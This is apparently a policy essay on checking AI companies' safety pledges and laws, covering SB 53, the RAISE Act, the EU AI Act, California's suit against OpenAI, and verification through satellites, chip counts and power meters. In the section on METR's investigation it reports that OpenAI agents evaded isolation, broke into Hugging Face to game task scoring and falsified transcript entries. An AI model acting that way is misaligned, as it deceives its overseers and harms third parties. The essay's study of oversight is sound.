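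The questions cover seven areas, from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content, and most are open-ended. One is how the organisation defines and classifies the risks of AI. A company can answer it truthfully by describing its committees and procedures, without mentioning a test score or a case in which the procedures failed. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies. A South Korean preparatory school also reported, which suggests that it was easy to qualify.

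The questionnaire still has some value, because an outsider can compare two companies' answers to the same question, or compare an answer with what the company does later. Narrower questions would make these comparisons much easier. For example, the OECD could ask each company to list every model its staff used internally before safety testing finished. An insider or a later investigation could then prove an answer false.

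### ASEAN's guide and safety network

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024 and added advice on generative AI a year later. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and human-centred design, and recommends ways for companies to apply them. Its use is voluntary, and no member state has to report how many companies follow it.

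In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing an AI safety network, through which members can share research and expertise. The network could eventually give smaller countries access to people who know how to test a model. But the declaration sets no limits on AI, and ASEAN has a poor record of building joint institutions by consensus. In November 2026 the haze centre in the 2002 treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed.

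Members can act faster alone, as Indonesia did against foreign fishing boats. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2025, which does not depend on the other members' consent.

### The United States and China on nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That single sentence is the clearest understanding on AI between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

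The parties are clear and the limit is fairly clear, but the two governments did not specify what evidence would show compliance or who would check it. It is hard to see how they could have, because an inspector would need to examine the computers and procedures through which a president orders a nuclear strike, which are among the most sensitive secrets either country has. This is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even an inspector with full access might not be able to tell whether a human is in control, because an officer who has four minutes to decide and always accepts the software's recommendation is only nominally in control.

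The promise probably also requires little change from either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It may still be useful to diplomats, who can quote it if one side's exercises or military writings suggest such a wish.

### Three laws that turn practices into duties

California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four requirements:

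1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
2. Publish a report before making a new frontier model available.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk, including risks from models that the company uses only internally.
4. Report critical safety incidents to that office. Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent.

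The first requirement closely matches what companies promised in Seoul. The law also means that a large developer can now be taken to court for failing to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring such a case (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

The law still lets companies write their own commitments, and a vague commitment carries little risk of a penalty. This gives companies a reason to avoid making precise promises, even though the law also encourages them to keep any they make. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

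New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The negotiated changes removed the original bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

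The European Union went furthest with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains in detail how to comply. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it meets the same legal duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

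Companies that sign that chapter must give the European Commission their safety framework and a report on each new model before its release. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
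| What officials can obtain | Risk assessments and incident reports | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports; on demand, documents and access to the model |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

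For a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, the maximum European penalty is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. A $1 million fine would do little to deter cheating by a company that expects to earn billions from releasing a model early.

European officials can also test a model themselves, which Californian and New York officials can't do under their laws. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how willingly it will use them.

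### Who gets to see the reports?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) lets the state check AI companies' promises, but it keeps much of the evidence confidential. Anyone can read a company's framework and its reports on released models. The bill exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from the state's public records law. The state's emergency office will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

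Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an incident report could show criminals how to steal a model. But, much as with export licences, an outsider who hears of an incident can't look up whether the company reported it.

The law also requires disclosure but does not specify how safe a model must be. Its findings acknowledge this limit, stating that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

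### California's suit against OpenAI

California officials concluded that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

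A lower threshold would not have solved the whole problem, because a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. OpenAI has said that it learned of this one from Hugging Face, days after the attack began.

Accusations that OpenAI had broken SB 53 began months earlier. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

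*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's next allegation, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. This allegation was simpler because anyone can check whether a document is on a website, although a court might still have to decide whether the law required OpenAI to publish it.

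At the end of September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, both much older than SB 53:

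- Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure conditions under close watch, while it failed to follow its own internal policies.
- Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a whole community. Californian cities and counties have used nuisance law against makers of lead paint. Here Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

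The fraud claim gives legal weight to voluntary assurances, because a company that had never described its safeguards could not have misled anyone about them, while the nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the hack.

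The complaint has already made some evidence public. In it, Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, even a prosecutor with subpoena power can struggle to obtain a company's internal information. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

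Private groups can't sue under SB 53, so they too have turned to the unfair competition law. In November Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents such as a false tip to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. The law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaigners.

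California has also begun to address who may audit an AI company, a question the White House accord left open. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised system for AI audits, including independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws.

### Do pledges prepare the way for laws or delay them?

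Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that such pledges let companies and governments find out what works before anyone writes it into law. California's SB 53 is their best example. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, most leading developers had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Legislators could therefore require something that already existed, which opponents could hardly call impossible. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The European code also draws on these frameworks, although the EU had agreed on the AI Act itself before the Seoul summit.

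Critics reply that companies use pledges to argue against stricter laws. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had voluntarily signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. WilmerHale notes that AI executives endorsed self-regulation in Washington in September 2026, while Newsom was deciding which of the year's AI bills to sign.

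The history of SB 53 partly supports the critics. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their models and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all signed the White House pledge a year before, opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 dropped those requirements and that lobbying weakened it further before it passed. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in ways that raised the risk of severe harm, so it might have covered the Hugging Face hack.

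It is harder to show that the pledges caused the veto. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them, and companies would have lobbied against the bill with or without a pledge. The pledges seem to have made it easier to pass requirements that copied them, but not ones that went further. California and New York both kept the duty to publish a framework and dropped the stricter rules.

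An accident may do more than pledges or lobbying to strengthen AI laws. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Other governments may follow California. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

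## What could outsiders check about frontier AI, and where do the comparisons fail?

Outsiders can already watch an AI data centre being built and estimate how many chips it holds. They need the company's cooperation or a court order to learn what those chips compute, and most of the technical tools for checking are still prototypes. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

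The table lists six things an outsider might want to check and the nearest counterpart in the older regimes.

| What to check | Main evidence | Who can obtain it | How ready is the method? | Closest past method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction and power | Satellite images and building permits | Anyone with a modest budget | In use | Satellites over Sumatra |
| Chip ownership and location | Sales records, counts on site, signals from the chips | Suppliers, governments and any inspectors the owner admits | Counting could start now; signals need more secure chips | Export-control records |
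| Size of training runs | Power readings and computing logs | A checker with a meter on site or access to the logs | Prototypes | Observers on tuna boats |
| Test results before release | Test logs and access to the model | Evaluators whom the company invites | In use, on the company's terms | FATF evaluations |
| Security of model weights | Staged attacks and access records | Hired testers | In use, but can't show that no copy has left | Military inspections |
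| Use inside the company | Computing logs, AI agents' transcripts, staff | Employees, invited investigators and prosecutors | Early trials | Observers on tuna boats |

### Buildings and chips

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. The firm SemiAnalysis sells companies access to a similar one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts can distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the large cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. The number and size of the fans show how much heat the cooling units can remove, and so roughly how much electricity the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling,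 which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

Analysts then estimate the number of chips by dividing the power by what each chip draws, plus an allowance for other equipment. If a site supplies 100 megawatts to its computers, each chip draws 1,000 watts and other equipment adds 74 per cent to that, the site holds about 57,000 chips.

About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some errors are larger. Its analysts once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. It misses many sites below 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard buildings are hard to assess because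 they have no obvious fans outside.

As with the fires in Sumatra, the images often can't show who is responsible. AI developers rent much of their computing, and the contracts for each building are often secret. A promise not to build any site above a certain size would still be easy to check. The largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so outsiders would usually spot a violation before the site opened.

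Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer may be able to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

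Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so this method needs better protection against tampering than current chips have.

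Chip records could work better than the export-control groups' notices because so few manufacturers would need monitoring. A government could compare the number of chips the factories shipped with the number inspectors counted. But the inspectors' count would miss smuggled chips, and a sales record shows who bought a chip but not who is currently renting it.

### Measuring a training run

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a country or company uses its chips:

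1. security features inside the chips that record what they do
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. spying by national intelligence agencies

The three technical methods need substantial research before they could withstand someone determined to cheat. Whistleblower programmes could start soonest, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company.

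Research on power meters moved quickly in 2026. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognise AI training when the operator was trying to disguise it. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that they could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, using five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 chip's power use. However, their probe took ten million readings a second from a single chip, and a company is unlikely to let outsiders attach probes to every chip it owns.

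Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried using a single power meter for a whole building to detect AI training. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. Answering customers' requests doesn't produce this steady rhythm, because the requests arrive at random.

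Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective of eight hiding methods concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small-scale experiments, an operator hiding its training needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model.

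In the detection formula, an 87 per cent daily chance of detection would deter most cheating, provided that detection had consequences. But nobody has tested this meter on a real data centre with many chips. It detects a rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it, and it can't measure how capable the resulting model is. A company could also split training among several cloud providers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument by Seferis and Fist that outsiders can detect split training only if they can recognise training at each provider.

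Like the observer on a tuna boat, the meter stays on site and takes readings that the operator doesn't control. But observers counted dead dolphins, which were the harm itself, while a meter shows only that training is under way. A closer precedent may be the cameras that nuclear inspectors leave running in sensitive plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites this surveillance as a model for monitoring chips.

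Computing logs would reveal more than a meter, but they contain trade secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the company keep its records and give the checker a digital fingerprint of each one, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The checker would later pick some records at random, and a secure computer that both sides have examined would test them and release only an answer in an agreed format. This could ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but it isn't ready to use. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

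### Tests, weights and work behind closed doors

An evaluator who tests a model before release needs to know that the company will release the same model. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing the model inside a sealed part of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip could then confirm that the released weights match the tested ones. Existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-funded government, but they could still reveal a careless substitution. A larger problem is that a good test result may mean little, because researchers are still learning how to measure dangerous abilities.

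Companies already invite outsiders to review their tests. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to make it dangerous, and sent the company 17 recommendations. OpenAI set guidelines for what the recommendations could cover, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. FATF evaluators are in a stronger position, because a country can't stop the other members from publishing a report it dislikes. The independence of the auditors hired under the White House accord will depend on their contracts.

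Whether weights are secure is harder to check, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Military inspectors can count tanks, but an inspector who finds a complete set of weights can't tell whether someone else has a copy. The best evidence comes from experts the company hires to attack its defences. If they get in, the defences are inadequate, but if they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

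An inspector could also test a limit on how fast data can leave the building. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection to the outside carries at most 1 megabyte per second, copying them out would take about 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. An inspector could measure the connection's speed without seeing the weights. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and a company that serves millions of customers would need much faster connections in some parts of the building.

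*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers keep an internal log of all their computing. Each entry would record the chips, the time, the user and, where relevant, the model. The developer would sort the entries into categories such as serving customers, safety work and research to make AI more capable, and might publish the totals every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

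This would show outsiders whether a company that had promised to slow down was using fewer chips to improve its models. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if the company was under strong pressure to cheat. They concede that safety work is hard to separate from capability work and that executives might lie. A company could call an experiment safety research when it mainly made the model better at coding.

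### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed example so far of a company inviting outsiders to examine what its AI did. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they accepted.

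OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The original plan was two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

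They learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could get credit anyway.

To check whether OpenAI had given them everything, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor of any company's records could use the same method.

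The investigators also faced two problems that fisheries observers never had. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and sometimes described deceptive behaviour too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

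OpenAI controlled most of the terms of the investigation. It set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the activity. OpenAI said it had shut that model off from its own researchers too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other subjects that were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its plans to fix them were adequate. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems was also mostly excluded, because it continued after the final date.

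OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR could describe the terms and say whether it thought anything important was missing. It reported nothing important missing, apart from redactions marked in the text. It also disclosed that, when making judgement calls, it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

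Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Another called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, but was glad that OpenAI had allowed the investigation at all. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

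The report is good evidence of what the agents did, since METR checked the data and published its doubts, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, which was mostly out of scope. OpenAI covered its own conduct in a separate 37-page report, which METR did not see in advance. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings. METR's report also left out of scope how the motives behind such misbehaviour arose in training, a question METR had called for investigators to ask a few weeks before the report came out, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

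Prosecutors can investigate a company without its invitation. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week the reports appeared, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Prosecutors can ask about subjects that OpenAI kept out of METR's investigation, though California's lawsuit suggests they may not get full answers.

### One pledge worked through

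Suppose a company makes this promise:

> From 1 April 2027, Company A and its subsidiaries will report to Auditor B every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, on any chips they own or rent, within 14 days of crossing that size. A run's total includes the operations used in every stage of training and in training any earlier model it builds on. Each quarter, Auditor B will receive complete computing logs and publish whether they match the reports.

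The threshold is the same as in California's law. The second sentence prevents the company from dividing one large run into several small ones.

*How much can the company compute?* Let Company A have about as many chips as Google's site in Omaha. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, uses 237 megawatts for its computers and cost $9.0 billion. Round the number of chips to 200,000. Each can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose that the company achieves 40 per cent of this in practice. Over a 90-day quarter it can then perform

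200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations

This is enough for about twelve runs at the threshold. With all its chips, the company could complete one in about a week.

Satellites would not be enough to reveal a missing report. Their estimate of the company's capacity could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which gives a range of 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations, and several secret runs would fit in that range. Auditor B therefore needs invoices to count the chips, a power meter to check whether they were busy, and logs to see what they were supposed to be doing.

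*How would the auditor find a run that the company had logged as something else?* It could choose log entries at random, with larger jobs more likely to come up, and examine the code and data for each. A secret run at the threshold would use a share s of the quarter's computing. If the auditor draws n entries and always recognises a mislabelled run, the chance of missing it is

(1 − s)ⁿ

Here s is about 8 per cent, so with 30 entries the auditor would miss the run about 8 per cent of the time. A miss is much more likely at larger companies. The table also applies Dean and Larsen's 6 per cent to all of a company's computing, to show how much could remain unexplained after a good audit.

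| Chips (in H100s) | Operations in a quarter | Unexplained at 6 per cent | Chance that 30 entries miss a secret run | Entries needed to catch it 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ | 8% | 36 |
| 1 million | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 61% | 183 |
| 5 million | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | 18 × 10²⁶ | 91% | 921 |

The smallest company's unexplained computing is too little for a secret run at the threshold, while the largest company's is enough for eighteen. A pledge for a very large company would need either a higher threshold or a much more thorough audit.

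Company A could also train on rented chips and leave them out of the logs. The auditor would have to ask the cloud providers, and might never hear of a small foreign one. Meters would also raise false alarms. If each meter had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, a meter at one site would raise one about every three years, but meters at fifty sites would raise about eighteen a year in total. Each alarm would need a follow-up visit before anyone accused the company. Honest mistakes are likely too, such as engineers forgetting to count work they repeated after a crash.

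Ten auditors at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. Repeating 0.1 per cent of the company's computing to check the logs, at $2 per chip-hour, would add about $3.5 million. Even if these guesses are several times too low, the audit would be cheap compared with a $9 billion site. Company A would probably worry more about letting outsiders read its training code than about the cost.

All of this would show only that the company had reported its large runs. Baker and colleagues stress that someone still has to work out whether such a technical rule reduces the danger.

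### Where the comparisons fail

Checks on AI have to work before and during training, because a developer has to train a dangerous model only once. The trained model is easy to copy, and a copy can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. No later inspection can establish how many copies exist. Most older regimes could miss one violation and still catch the next. For example, a fishing fleet that kills 5,000 dolphins one year has to go out again to kill more the next, so observers get another chance to count.

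A limit on computing also goes out of date as developers learn to produce equally able models with less computing, whereas a tonne of halibut means the same in every year's quota. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing each year to produce a model of a given ability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take about 10²⁵ in 2028, well below the reporting threshold. The signatories would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more companies each time.

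Tests of AI models are easier to game than a count of tanks, though inspectors in the older regimes also had to watch for tricks. A company can train a model on questions like those in the test, and even a simple number such as perplexity can be manipulated. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that inspectors counting tanks did not face.

AI developers' secrets are also worth more. An observer on a tuna boat learned little that a rival fleet could use, whereas an auditor who reads a developer's training code could learn ideas worth billions. Governments could keep military inspectors out of buildings and vehicles, but AI auditors need to see what is inside the computers.

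Supporters of verification reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that few companies make the chips. This reply is strong for now because the largest training runs need buildings that anyone can find in a satellite image. It will weaken if training across many small sites becomes efficient. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will happen and that models will need much less computing. They still expect verification to work, but inspectors would have to cover both small and large data centres.

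The older regimes mostly bound states, while many AI promises come from companies. Companies can merge, rent computing abroad or quickly rewrite their policies. But they also answer to courts and investors, as Russia did not when it stopped sending its military data. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that a company first publish its computing figures in the safety framework that California's law requires, and later in its financial disclosures, where a false statement could bring serious liability. They expect that executives would then carefully check the figures themselves to avoid lying. This works only where the courts can reach the company. A judge in California can order OpenAI to hand over its logs, but has no practical way to get them from DeepSeek in Hangzhou.
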